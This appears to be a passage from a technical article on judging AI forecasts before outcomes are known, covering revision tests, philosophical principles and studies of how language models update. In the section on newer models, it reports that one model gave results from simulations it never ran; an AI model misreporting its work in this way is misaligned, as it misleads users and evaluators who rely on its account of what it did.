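Suppose the system thinks the committee is equally likely to approve or reject a bill, but committees like this one reject 80 percent of such bills. The system still responds to each vote exactly as it should. Over many bills, its average later forecast is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42, so its forecasts fall by an average of 18 points. Movement is still 0.09, but uncertainty falls by an average of only 0.054. The system seems to overreact, although its only error was in its initial beliefs. If committees approved 80 percent of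 the bills instead, uncertainty would fall by an average of 0.126 and the same system would seem to underreact.

A developer who wants to fix the system needs to know which kind of error it made, though this hardly matters for deciding whether to trust it. One way to find out is to record the system's probabilities for the intermediate events. If it gave committee approval a 50 percent chance and approval came 20 percent of the time, the error is in the prior.

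The movement test sometimes barely detects a wrong prior. Augenblick and Rabin simulated a forecaster that updated perfectly but started at 60 percent when it should have started at 50. With 100 questions, the test flagged this forecaster 6 percent of the time, about as often as it would flag a flawless one. Checking whether the average revision was zero caught the error 52 percent of the time, so an evaluator should use both tests.

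Comparing movement with the fall in uncertainty cannot reveal predictable revisions to a forecast of 50 percent, where 2*p* − 1 is zero. If a system's forecasts of 50 percent always became 75 percent, the direction of its revisions would be perfectly predictable, yet its movement (0.0625) would equal its fall in uncertainty. The tests also miss a forecaster that overlooks evidence altogether, because its forecasts look just like those of a rational forecaster that never had the evidence.

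Two forecasts can also look right when the revision between them is meaningless. Suppose that instead of reading about the vote, the system tosses a coin and moves to 90 or 30 percent depending on the result. The average is still 60, and movement still equals the fall in uncertainty. But the bill's real chance is still 60 percent, so both the 90s and the 30s later tend to move back toward 60, and by resolution the expected total movement is 0.42 instead of 0.24. To detect the error, an evaluator therefore needs at least a third observation, either another forecast or the outcome.

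A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still fail these tests. For example, one that uses only the newest opinion poll can be perfectly calibrated, since each forecast is right given that poll, but its forecasts will jump around for months without becoming any more certain. Augenblick and Rabin found a milder case in the baseball website FanGraphs, whose win probabilities were well calibrated but moved about 7 percent too little.

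### Tests of forecast revisions in economics

Economists have long tested forecasts by their revisions, because banks and official bodies publish a series of forecasts for the same number, such as next year's inflation. *Rational expectations and fixed event forecasts*, a Bank of England paper, uses a survey in which people typically forecast the same inflation figure 23 times over two years. One of its tests, which requires knowing the outcome, is whether the final errors could have been predicted from earlier revisions.

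Another test uses only the forecasts. *Forecasting Efficiency* (Nordhaus, 1987) defines a forecast as weakly efficient if nobody could predict its revisions or errors from its past revisions. Suppose new evidence justifies a fall from 70 to 40 percent, but the forecaster moves to 55 first and to 40 a month later. Anyone who knew that the forecaster regularly did this could predict the second step from the first. Nordhaus ran 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and 50 showed a positive correlation between successive revisions, which suggests that these forecasters took in news too slowly.

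That need not contradict the excessive movement of the geopolitical forecasters, because the two tests look for different patterns. Nordhaus tests whether a revision continues the previous one, while Augenblick and Rabin test whether forecasts drift back towards 50 percent. The studies also covered different forecasters and subjects. It would be a mistake to assume either fault in an AI system before testing it. Some tests of language models, such as the Martingale Score, measure whether the current belief predicts the next revision.

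Patton and Timmermann (2011), in *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds*, developed a larger set of tests, many of which use a later forecast in place of the outcome. If a system forecasts the same questions every month from January to December, several of these tests carry over directly:

- The forecasts should spread out over the year. With more information, a rational forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones more sharply, so December's forecasts should vary at least as much as January's.
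- January's forecasts should on average be at least as far from December's as June's are.
- A line fitted to December's forecasts as a function of January's should have a slope of 1 and pass through zero. If forecasts of 90 and 10 percent turn into 80 and 20 percent on average, the slope is 0.75, and the January forecasts were too extreme by the standard of the December ones.
- The average squared revision between January and June should be no more than twice the average product of that revision and the December forecast.

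The last test detects noise well because a revision that reflects real news persists in later forecasts, while a random error in one month's answer does not. For a rational forecaster, the average product equals the average squared revision, so the factor of two leaves some margin. Forecasts break the limit when noise accounts for more than half of the average squared revision. In simulations with 100 observations and equally noisy forecasts at each horizon, the test detected the noise roughly 70 to 99 percent of the time. The better-known check that errors grow with distance from the event had little power.

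Patton and Timmermann found that replacing the outcome with a late forecast can make a test of rationality more powerful. A late forecast is less affected by chance than the outcome, and for economic data it also avoids the measurement errors in official figures. They tested the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts of GDP growth and two measures of inflation over 79 quarters from 1981 to 2000. Taken together, the tests rejected rationality for all three series at the 5 percent level. For GDP growth, the strongest evidence against rationality came from a test that used the forecast for the current quarter instead of the official figure. The results may be a little unfair to the staff, who sometimes had to assume a path for interest rates that they might not have expected.

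Patton and Timmermann acknowledge the main limitation, which is that tests without outcomes check only whether forecasts are consistent with each other, not whether they relate to the real world. Someone could simulate an imaginary economy, forecast it perfectly and label the results as forecasts of US inflation, and they would pass every test that uses only forecasts. The tests can still detect some mistaken models. In one example, each value of a series depends mainly on the value two periods earlier, but the forecaster consistently assumes that only the latest value matters. The average squared revision then gets smaller as the gap between forecasts grows, when it should get larger.

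For numbers other than probabilities, the size of revisions means little without a scale. An estimate of a policy's effect on GDP could change greatly for years and still be rational if the possible effects are large enough. Augenblick and Rabin show that the movement rule still works if the forecaster also states the variance it expects. Known limits on the quantity also cap the expected movement. For a predicted rating of 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, like the one for the council's bus advice, the expected movement can be no more than (10 − 6) × (6 − 0) = 24. The actual rating was 3, so the movement was (6 − 3)² = 9, well within that limit.

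### The Reflection principle

The tests so far compare averages. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a stronger requirement in 1984, which he called Reflection. If a forecaster supposes that its later probability for *H* will be *r*, its present probability for *H*, on that supposition, should also be *r*:

*P*(*H* | later forecast = *r*) = *r*.

For the bill, this means the system should now believe that if its forecast next week is 90 percent, the bill will have a 90 percent chance of passing. The martingale property follows from Reflection by averaging over the possible values of *r*, but it does not imply Reflection. For example, a system that knows it will revise its forecast by tossing a coin can satisfy the martingale property, but it should not think the bill 90 percent likely to pass just because the coin will take its forecast there.

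Reflection follows from probability theory if three premises hold:

1. The forecaster will learn exactly one of a set of possible facts, and what it learns will be true.
2. It will keep what it already knows and respond to the new fact by conditionalization.
3. It is certain of both these things now, and knows what forecast each fact would lead to.

Under these premises, the forecaster will later forecast 90 percent only if it has learned a fact that makes *H* 90 percent likely. Several facts might do this, but averaging over them still gives 90 percent. So the probability of *H*, given a later forecast of 90 percent, is 90 percent.

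Van Fraassen defended Reflection with a betting argument that did not depend on these premises. It assumes that a rational person will accept bets at the odds their probabilities imply, both now and later. If the person violates Reflection, a bookmaker who knows their probabilities can offer them a series of bets that guarantees a loss. Suppose someone puts the bill at 60 percent today and knows they will put it at 50 percent next week whatever happens. They pay 60p today for a ticket worth £1 if the bill passes, sell it back next week for 50p, and lose 10p for certain. The argument also assumes that anyone open to a sure loss of this kind is irrational.

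That last step is the weak one. A bookmaker could buy the ticket from one person at 50p and sell it to another at 60p, and the pair would lose 10p between them, but nobody would call either of them irrational. The argument applies to a single person only if people must agree with their own future beliefs in a way that they needn't agree with anyone else's.

### Memory loss

The philosopher William Talbott objected that people forget. Someone eating spaghetti tonight is, say, 99 percent sure of it. In a year they will have forgotten the meal and will think it only about 10 percent likely that they had spaghetti on this date. Knowing this now gives them no reason to doubt what they are eating. Their later belief will be reasonable given what they remember, but it will rest on less evidence than they have now, so premise 2 fails.

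The movement test would detect the forgetting, since the belief moves by 0.79 while its uncertainty rises from about 0.01 to 0.09. But an evaluator who assumed the later belief was better would wrongly fault the earlier forecast.

A successor model can have less information about a question even if it has more overall. Its developers may have filtered out some sources, a web page that the older model read may have disappeared, or the older model may have had access to a private document. If the successor then gives a different probability, the earlier forecast may still be the better one. Evaluators can reduce this problem by storing everything the older model read when making its forecast and giving it to the successor along with the new evidence. This doesn't restore what only the older model learned in training, so some lost information will go unnoticed.

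### Foreseen irrationality

David Christensen's objection concerns later beliefs that a person has good reason to distrust. In his example, a drug makes people believe they can fly. Someone about to take it may know that in an hour they will be sure they can fly, but they should not now think they will probably be able to. Premise 2 fails again, because the drug changes the belief rather than evidence.

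Training can change a model's forecasts without giving it any evidence about the questions. Suppose a developer trains a successor on ratings from people who like confident answers, and events to which it assigns a 90 percent probability happen only 70 percent of the time. An older model's forecast of 70 percent for one of these events may have been exactly right, but an evaluator who treated the successor's 90 percent as correct would judge the older forecast 20 points too low.

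Under a better version of Reflection, the forecaster considers what the later forecast implies, given everything known about how the system produces it. In practice, an evaluator can measure the successor's calibration on resolved questions and adjust its forecasts before making the comparison, for example by treating its 90 percent as 70 percent. This works only if the successor makes similar errors on open questions. The adjustment would not correct a bias that affects forecasts about the next decade but not those about the next month.

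A forecaster also can't foresee a training method that nobody has invented yet. The older model might reasonably expect its successors to be better in general, as they usually have been, without knowing how the particular successor that judges it will differ. In that case the third premise doesn't hold either, so the older model's failure to predict the successor's answer isn't evidence that it is irrational.

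### Time-slice rationality

The philosopher Brian Hedden rejects the idea that people have a special duty to agree with themselves over time. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, he compares a physicist called Frank, who switches between interpretations of quantum mechanics several times a day without any new evidence, with a conference of physicists who disagree about the same question. Frank seems irrational, but the conference does not. Hedden argues that this is because the physicists at the conference have different evidence, while Frank has the same evidence all day. If the physicists all had the same evidence, they too would be required to agree.

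Hedden argues that what someone should believe at a given time does not directly depend on what they believe at other times, and that they should treat their own past and future beliefs as they would treat another person's. He supports this with a case in which a machine scans a woman in New York, destroys her body and creates exact copies in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the same person as the original, but knowing the Los Angeles copy's evidence is enough to work out what she should believe. Conditionalization relates a person's beliefs only to that same person's earlier beliefs, so applying it to her would require first settling whether she is the same person.

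Giving two copies of the same forecaster different documents is a thought experiment for people, but anyone with a model's weights can do it. An evaluator can judge both copies' forecasts without deciding which copy is the original.

One could replace identity with similarity and require a later believer to respect an earlier one's beliefs to the extent that the two are psychologically continuous. Hedden doubts that anyone can make this rule precise, since continuity comes in degrees, and he sees no reason why similarity should count as evidence about the question. Both problems apply to successor models. A successor may share most of its predecessor's training data or very little, and there is no formula for how much its forecasts should then depend on the predecessor's.

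Hedden proposes replacing Reflection with deference to people one takes to be experts. On this view, a successor model has authority because it has better evidence and reasons better, and sharing a developer or product name with the older model adds nothing. If a rival company's model forecasts better, it is the better judge. The only remaining reason to use the same system is that it makes the comparison cleaner.

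Giving the old model and its successor the same stored research, as Bosse and colleagues did with several models, also tests rationality by Hedden's standard. If the two have the same relevant background knowledge and still give different probabilities, at least one has misjudged the evidence. Some philosophers think the same evidence can support more than one reasonable probability, so a small difference may not indicate an error, but even these philosophers could hardly defend both 20 and 80 percent.

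The weakness of Hedden's position is that it allows a careless forecaster to count as rational. A forecaster that deletes its notes every night and then believes exactly what the remaining evidence supports is rational at every moment by his standard, but it is a bad forecaster, and its forecasts would move far too much. Anyone choosing an AI forecaster would want to know about this, whether or not philosophers call it irrational.

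## How language models revise their forecasts in practice

Researchers have begun to test whether language models revise their beliefs as a rational forecaster would. The experiments differ most in what happens between the earlier and later beliefs. In some, the model only reasons briefly. In others, it receives a news item or the results of a hundred coin flips, and in one it receives three months of news. None covers a period of years, for which evaluators most need an alternative to waiting for the outcome.

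### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test whether a model's starting belief predicts how that belief will change. For many questions, they take the belief before reasoning, *b*, and the belief afterwards, *b*′, and fit a straight line:

*b*′ − *b* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*b* + error.

The slope *β*₁ is the Martingale Score. A rational forecaster has a score of zero, by the martingale property. A positive score means that high probabilities tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, which the researchers call belief entrenchment. With a score of 0.1, for example, a belief that starts at 80 percent moves up by 6 percentage points relative to one that starts at 20 percent. A negative score means that beliefs tend to move back towards the middle.

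The score is one less than the slope in Patton and Timmermann's regression of later forecasts on earlier ones. It doesn't include the intercept, *β*₀, so a model whose forecasts all fell by ten points would get a perfect score of zero. Evaluators should therefore also check the average revision.

Some questions were forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, and others came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. In a third set, the model played a conference official deciding whether to accept a machine-learning paper based on its abstract and reviews. Six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, either reasoned step by step alone or debated copies of themselves. In some runs the model had no special instructions, in some it was told to be critical of its prior opinion, and in some it was told to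 argue only for what it already believed.

Because models' stated probabilities are often unreliable, He and colleagues did not ask the forecasting model for any. Instead, they had a second model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and give a probability after each step. They prompted this judge for its own assessment "as an independent third-party observer", so the score measures how the reasoning would change a reader's estimate. GPT-4o's probabilities correlated at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two human readers, on about 20 problems each. Readers seem to agree on where an argument is heading, but the forecasting model's own probabilities might have moved differently.

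When the models reasoned alone, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. They averaged 0.037 on forecasting questions, 0.086 on paper reviews and 0.103 on the Reddit opinions. These figures are for a single reasoning step, so the effect may add up over a long chain. All three negative scores came from paper reviews in which the model was told to argue only for its existing belief, even though that instruction should have produced the most entrenchment. The effect disappeared in debates about forecasting questions, where 12 of the 18 scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero.

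The Martingale Score was also somewhat related to accuracy. For each combination of model, instructions and reasoning style, He and colleagues compared the score's distance from zero with the average Brier score on more than a hundred questions. Combinations with Martingale Scores further from zero tended to make worse forecasts. When models reasoned alone about forecasting questions, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, the score for always answering 50 percent, while a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to one slightly worse.

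This relation is encouraging for anyone who wants to evaluate forecasts without outcomes, because calculating the Martingale Score doesn't require them. But the relation holds between whole set-ups, so it can't show which of a model's forecasts are bad. He and colleagues concede that they did not establish it for paper reviews. The evidence also comes from models that were barely better than a constant forecast of 50 percent, and the relation may not hold for systems that forecast as well as the best humans.

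A positive score can arise even when reasoning improves the forecasts. If a model starts at 60 percent when it should start at 70, and reasoning takes it to 70, the reasoning has corrected an underconfident forecast. Many such corrections would produce a positive slope. Reasoning did move beliefs slightly closer to the truth on average, so some of the measured entrenchment was probably harmless.

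The "later" belief in this experiment comes at the end of a reasoning process, not months afterwards. When a model reasons alone, it learns nothing new about the world between the two measurements. The scores therefore show whether models weigh arguments evenly, and provide little evidence of how the same models would respond to six months of news. An evaluator could run the same regression on forecasts made six months apart, but random noise would be a much bigger problem.

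### Noise in the first answer

Suppose a model's forecasts are rational except that each answer contains an independent random error. When the error makes the first answer too high, the second will probably be lower, and when it makes the first too low, the second will probably be higher. The starting belief then predicts the change even though the model has no bias. If the errors have variance *s*², and the first forecasts would have variance *V* across questions without them, the slope is

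*β*₁ = −*s*² / (*V* + *s*²).

With a standard deviation of 20 points for the forecasts and 5 points for the errors, this is −0.0025/0.0425, or about −0.06. If the standard deviation of the errors is 10 points, it is −0.2. Even −0.06 would make the average entrenchment score on forecasting questions, 0.037, negative.

Noise probably affected He and colleagues' results less than this, because the judge wrote all the probabilities for one chain of reasoning in a single response. If its first number was too high, the later ones probably were too, and the error largely cancelled out when the numbers were subtracted. Whatever noise remained made the scores too low, so it can't explain why most scores were positive, though it might explain some of the negative ones in the debates.

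Errors in forecasts made months apart will not cancel in this way. The evaluator can avoid this problem by asking the question twice on the first date, in separate sessions, and using one answer as the starting belief in the regression and the other to calculate the change. Because the errors in the two answers are independent, the spurious negative slope disappears.

Forecasts from different dates normally come from different conversations, and models are much less coherent across conversations than within one. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three models for probabilities of related future events and checked whether the answers were consistent with each other. More than half of the sets of answers usually broke a basic rule of probability when each answer came from a separate conversation, but only 10 percent did when Gemini 2.5 Pro gave all the answers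 in one conversation.

How a model is asked can also shift its answers when there is no new information. In its repeated-answer test, *From Drift to Coherence* recorded the exact probability that Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B gave each multiple-choice option before every answer. A model's own guesses carry no information about the right answer, so the average probabilities should not have changed. Llama's shifted noticeably over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

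Starting the list with five answers that the model had given separately prevented most of this drift. On a test of common-sense questions, it also raised Llama's accuracy from 50 to 78 percent, which was its score when asked only once. The instruction to keep answering had apparently made the answers less accurate. An evaluator who changed a question's format between January and June could mistake an effect like this for a change of belief.

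The researchers also trained Llama to drift less, but this did not always make it better calibrated. On a set of science questions, the original model, asked once, had an average gap of 13 points between its stated confidence and its actual accuracy. The gap was 19 points for a trained version that first saw one of its own answers, and 8 points for another that first saw five separate answers.

### Forecasts before and after a news item

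Yuan and colleagues compared how small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the Metaculus crowd revised their forecasts after real news. They classified each revision as up, down or unchanged. The models' revisions matched the crowd's between 21 and 35 percent of the time, while random guessing would match about 33 percent of the time. Every model's forecasts were also further from the crowd's after the news than before it.

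Yuan and colleagues conclude that language models respond too weakly to new evidence, but their test was harsh. The crowd could read everything published between the two dates, while the model saw only a title and headline from one article. In the main version, the models also answered on a scale from 1 to 10, so they could not express a move from 62 to 65 percent. The scoring nevertheless counted even the smallest move by the crowd as a change.

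However, the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model's rate of agreement fell from 34 to 30 percent when it received every collected news item in order instead of only the latest. Showing the models the human forecast made no measurable difference. Lack of information therefore can't be the whole explanation, at least for models of this size.

The same reasoning model did much better, agreeing with the crowd 49 percent of the time, when the researchers asked it directly whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all. Subtracting one noisy probability from another can hide a change that the model can identify. An evaluator could ask for both the direction and the probabilities, then examine cases where they conflict, such as an answer of "up" alongside a lower forecast.

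### Evidence of known strength

Nobody knows exactly how far a news item should move a forecast. Researchers can avoid this difficulty by using a model's own probabilities as the standard, or by inventing problems that have an exact answer.

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, took the first approach. They measured how likely a model considered a piece of evidence under each of two hypotheses, and how much the evidence changed the model's odds. If a model treats the evidence as four times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second, its odds on the first should quadruple. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the logarithms of the expected and actual changes in odds, over 6,460 cases.

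The coefficient rose with model size, from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with 14 billion parameters. Its correlation with the logarithm of parameter count was 0.906. But every model changed its odds too little. For the Qwen model, the slope of actual on expected changes was 0.48, so evidence that should have quadrupled the odds would have roughly doubled them.

Imran and colleagues do not know why, but they suspect that the pieces of evidence were unusual phrases to which the models gave very low probabilities. Measurement error may also contribute. If quirks of wording distort the expected changes, they flatten the fitted slope, and a model that responds correctly will appear to respond too little. The study also used only pretrained models with no further training to follow instructions or reason.

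In one part of *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven models a sequence of 100 coin flips, one at a time, and read off the probability each gave to heads on the next flip. If every possible bias of the coin was equally likely at the start, the correct probability after *t* flips with *h* heads is exactly (*h* + 1)/(*t* + 2). After three heads in four flips, for example, it is 67 percent.

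The models were all from the Llama 3 or Qwen 2.5 families and had between 3 and 70 billion parameters. Their forecasts usually moved in the right direction, but those from the smaller models often stayed too close to 50 percent, and those from the larger models frequently overshot towards 0 or 100. The smaller models also gave noticeably different answers when they saw all the flips in a single prompt.

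In a second task, the models saw 50 film ratings by one person and had to identify which of four types of viewer the person was, then predict their rating of another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately but did not reliably make better predictions. Similarly, a forecaster could correctly conclude that the tram line's contractor is unreliable but fail to adjust the predicted opening date.

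Conversation also distorted models' judgments. When models judged disputes posted on Reddit, they sided with the person telling the story more often if they had been talking to that person than if they had only read the same account. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models playing games updated roughly as they should in the early rounds, but less well as the game went on. A long forecasting session might suffer from both problems, which is a reason to collect later forecasts in a new session.

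### Forecasts of numbers

Economists' standard test for overreaction checks whether upward revisions tend to be followed by outcomes below the revised forecast. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied this test to Qwen3-32B. The model received 40 past values of a series and forecast the next two. It then received one more value and forecast again, for 40 rounds, so most values had both an early forecast and a revised one.

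The series differed in persistence, the share of each value's distance from the average that carries over to the next. The best forecast is always the long-run average when persistence is 0, and the latest value when persistence is 1, because every change is then permanent. Regressing the forecast error on the revision gave a slope of −0.456 at a persistence of 0, which weakened steadily to −0.260 at a persistence of 1. At a persistence of 0, when a model raised its forecast by 10, the outcome tended to be about 4.6 below the new forecast. An earlier experiment found the same pattern in people.

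The result at zero persistence is weaker evidence of overreaction than it looks. If the model's forecasts varied at random around the correct average, a forecast that happened to be too high would look like an upward revision followed by an outcome below the forecast. The slope would be −0.5, close to the measured figure. At a persistence of 1, random errors alone would have to be about three quarters as large as the changes in the series to produce the measured slope, so overreaction is the more plausible explanation there.

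A second experiment avoids the problem because it measures the response to past data directly. Gao and colleagues gave the model a year of monthly returns for companies in the S&P 500 index, without names or dates. For each extra percentage point a share had gained in the latest month, the model forecast about 0.39 points more for the next, although shares that have just done well tend to do slightly worse afterwards. After training on earlier real returns, it forecast 0.12 points less. Similar training on about 30,000 examples also removed the measurable overreaction in the artificial series.

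*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models avoided the error without special training. The study gave several models the same kind of series and calculated the persistence implied by each model's forecasts. Smaller models such as Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash treated the series as more persistent than they were, while the larger models from the same families, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, came close to the true figure. Qwen3-32B has the bias even though it is newer than all of these models, so a recent release date doesn't guarantee that a model is free of it.

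Other models overreacted in some conditions and underreacted in others. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini forecast demand in the role of managers. When demand was stable, they adjusted their forecasts by 8 to 16 percent of their latest error, although they should have ignored it. When demand kept shifting, they adjusted by only 20 to 33 percent of the error, although they should have adjusted by 94 percent. The models hardly distinguished between temporary and lasting changes, much like the people Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler studied.

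This pattern could explain some of the conflicting results, because models would revise too little in tests with strong evidence and too much in tests with weak evidence. But it doesn't explain why Qwen3-32B overreacted even where every change was permanent, or why the larger models in the coin experiment overshot after dozens of flips.

The choice of test also accounts for some of the disagreement. Random noise makes a model look unresponsive in the study by Imran and colleagues and overresponsive in the regression by Gao and colleagues, and it lowers the Martingale Score. A single noisy model could therefore fail all three tests and appear to have contradictory faults. Nobody can say whether language models in general revise too much or too little until someone runs several of these tests on one current model, with repeated answers to measure the noise.

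### Whether newer models do better

Newer models do much better when the problem states how strong the evidence is and they can calculate before answering. Filbry and colleagues invented families of proteins with made-up names and told each model how likely every experimental result was for each of eight proteins. The model chose experiments, saw the results and gave a probability for each protein. Without reasoning, all five models tested gave the true protein a final probability more than 30 percentage points below that given by a program that applied Bayes' theorem exactly and chose its own experiments.

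Three of the five models, all from 2026, could also reason before answering. With reasoning switched on, they gave almost exactly the right probabilities, and one of them, Gemma 4 31B, matched the program throughout. The remaining mistakes were arithmetic errors. The same models had failed without reasoning, so the improvement came from working through the calculation.

In a harder version, no formula gives the answer, and simulation is the only practical method. Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the problem correctly but reported results from simulations it had not run. When the researchers let it run code, it wrote a working simulation, and its results matched the program's. The coin-flip study and the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient study both read probabilities directly from models without letting them reason, so their results are a poor guide to what a current forecasting system with tools can do.

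The results are less impressive on real news, which does not come with stated probabilities. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed the news from late December 2025 to late March 2026 to AI agents whose training had ended earlier. Each simulated day, the agents could search articles published up to that date, revise their forecasts on 330 questions and see the answers to any that had resolved. The questions had no fixed options, so the agents proposed up to five possible answers to each question and gave each answer a probability.

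GPT 5.5 did best by a wide margin, and by the end its top answer was right on about 25 percent of the questions. The researchers scored the probabilities on a scale where a confident right answer scores 1, no forecast scores 0, and complete confidence in wrong answers scores −1. Several of the other models scored below zero in their standard set-ups. Some models hardly revised their forecasts. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus at first submitted forecasts on day one and then kept skipping to the next day, until the researchers added instructions encouraging them to update.

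Goel and colleagues compared how well the agents revised by starting them all from the same bad forecasts, made by Qwen3.6 Plus. None of them got its score back up to zero in three months, though GPT 5.5 and others had scored above zero when they started from their own forecasts. The agents did improve, but they stayed too close to the inherited forecasts when they should have discarded them, despite feedback showing that those forecasts were losing points.

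The most useful comparison for evaluators is between revising a forecast and making a new one. GPT 5.5 reached 17.9 percent accuracy with no new articles after the first day, and 24.8 percent when it updated its forecasts as news arrived. It reached 31.2 percent when the researchers asked it each question separately, one day before the answer was due, without showing it an earlier forecast. Updating therefore achieved about half of the improvement that the new information made possible.

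Attachment to earlier forecasts may explain only part of this loss. The model also had to handle hundreds of questions in the simulation, compared with one in each separate run. Goel and colleagues saw agents treat their old notes as established facts, which led to overconfident mistakes. But all three models they tested without notes did worse than with them, partly because they lost useful evidence and sometimes overreacted to weak articles.

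These results suggest that a retrospective check is better done by asking for the later forecast in a new session, with the stored evidence but without the earlier probability. This is likely to give a better forecast to compare with the old one. FutureSim's records contain dated forecasts, later revisions and outcomes for the same questions, so researchers could also use them to test whether large revisions are a sign of bad earlier forecasts.

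## When a later judgment can replace the outcome

Evaluators could score forecasts without waiting for the outcome if they could use a later judgment in its place. Suppose a system gives the tram line a 70 percent chance of opening on time, then a year later lowers that to 40 percent. Treating the later figure as the outcome gives the first forecast a score of (0.7 − 0.4)² = 0.09. A later judgment used this way is called a proxy outcome. A proxy outcome can be wrong about the tram line and still be useful, as long as forecasters' average scores over many questions rate them the way scores from real outcomes would.

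The argument for proxy outcomes has three premises:

1. The later judge knows more than the forecaster did.
2. The judge is calibrated given everything it knows, including the forecast. For example, when the forecaster said 70 percent and the judge says 40, the event happens 40 percent of the time.
3. The judge does not share the forecaster's errors.

### The decomposition

Let *p* be the forecast, *q* the later judgment and *Y* the outcome, which is 1 or 0. The forecast's error, *p* − *Y*, is the sum of *p* − *q* and *q* − *Y*. Squaring this and averaging over many questions gives

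E[(*p* − *Y*)²] = E[(*p* − *q*)²] + E[(*q* − *Y*)²] + 2E[(*p* − *q*)(*q* − *Y*)],

where E means the average. The left-hand side is the expected Brier score. This equation holds for any judge, however bad.

Calibration simplifies the last two terms. If an event happens with probability *q*, then (*q* − *Y*)² averages *q*(1 − *q*). Among questions with the same *p* and *q*, the outcomes average *q*, so *q* − *Y* averages zero and the last term, called the cross term, disappears. This leaves

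E[(*p* − *Y*)²] = E[(*p* − *q*)²] + E[*q*(1 − *q*)].

An evaluator can calculate both remaining terms before the question resolves. For the tram forecast, they are 0.09 and 0.24, so its expected Brier score is 0.33.

The derivation uses only the second premise. The first premise makes the proxy informative, because a judge that has learned nothing new can only repeat the forecast. The third follows from the second, since a judge that repeats the forecaster's mistakes can't be calibrated given the forecast. It is still worth stating separately because evaluators usually test calibration by grouping questions only by the judge's probability, and a judge that shares the forecaster's errors can pass that test.

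For example, suppose a forecaster says 90 percent on half the questions, where the right probability is 50 percent, and 50 percent on the other half, where the right probability is 90 percent. The judge says 70 percent every time. Since 70 percent of the events happen, the judge looks perfectly calibrated. The formula gives 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25, but the forecaster's real Brier score is 0.33, and the missing 0.08 is the cross term. The judge moved each forecast in the right direction but only half as far as it should have, much as the agents in the FutureSim experiment stayed too close to the forecasts they inherited.

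The formula also fails if the judge has lost some of the forecaster's evidence. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives some events a 90 percent chance and an equal number a 10 percent chance, and the judge gives every event 50 percent. The judge again looks calibrated, but the formula gives 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41 when the real score is 0.09.

An evaluator can detect both problems on resolved questions by checking whether the judge's errors, *Y* − *q*, are related to its disagreement with the forecaster, *p* − *q*. The judge has stayed too close to the forecast if events happen less often than it said when the forecast was higher than its own probability, and more often when the forecast was lower. The opposite pattern means that it has given the forecast too little weight. Applying the result to a question about 2036 requires assuming that the judge behaves the same way on long-range questions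 as on resolved ones.

### Why a small gap can be misleading

The gap alone, E[(*p* − *q*)²], is a misleading score because it measures how much the forecaster changed its mind, and a forecaster that never revises has a gap of zero. Suppose two forecasters say 50 percent on the same questions, and half of the events happen. One learns the answers before the deadline and ends at 0 or 100 percent, for a gap of 0.25. The other ignores all news and stays at 50 percent, for a gap of zero. Their identical first forecasts have the same Brier score, 0.25. Adding *q*(1 − *q*) to the gap corrects the comparison. This term is zero for the first forecaster and 0.25 for the second, so both total 0.25.

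That correction fails if the forecaster is overconfident in both judgments. Suppose it assigns 90 percent both times to events that happen half the time. The gap is zero and *q*(1 − *q*) is 0.09, so the formula gives an excellent score of 0.09. The real Brier score is ½ × 0.1² + ½ × 0.9² = 0.41. The cross term is zero because *p* equals *q*, so the whole error comes from replacing (*q* − *Y*)², which averages 0.41, with *q*(1 − *q*). Comparing the two judgments can't reveal this error, however many questions the evaluator uses.

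A large gap can be equally misleading. Let *r* be the probability supported by the evidence available at the time of the forecast. If the judge is calibrated, the expected gap on a question is (*p* − *r*)² plus the variance of *q*, which reflects news that nobody could have predicted. Such news accounts for all of the 0.09 gap between the two forecasts for the bill.

### One judge for several forecasters

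If the same judge assesses all forecasters on the same questions, unpredictable news affects their gaps equally. Subtracting one forecaster's gap from another's therefore removes the effects of both the news and the judge's remaining uncertainty.

Holzmann and Klar (2021), in *Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation*, prove a general version of this result. A proxy preserves the ranking of forecasters if it has the same expected value as the real outcome, given the information available when they made their forecasts. This condition is weaker than calibration. A judge that overreacted to the committee vote and moved to 100 or 20 percent, instead of 90 or 30, would still average 60 and rank forecasters correctly.

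The table shows three forecasters assessing many bills like this one. Ana follows the evidence, while Ben and Cleo never revise. The common judge also follows the evidence, so it assigns a probability of 90 or 30 percent after the vote.

| Forecaster | Before the vote | After the vote | Gap from own later forecast | Own gap plus own *q*(1 − *q*) | Gap from common judge | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
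| Ana | 60% | 90% or 30% | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Ben | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Cleo | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.33 |

Judging each forecaster by their own later forecast puts Ana, the best of the three, last. Adding each forecaster's own remaining uncertainty puts Cleo, the worst, first, because she claims to have very little uncertainty left. The common judge ranks them correctly, and the differences between their gaps equal the differences between their Brier scores.

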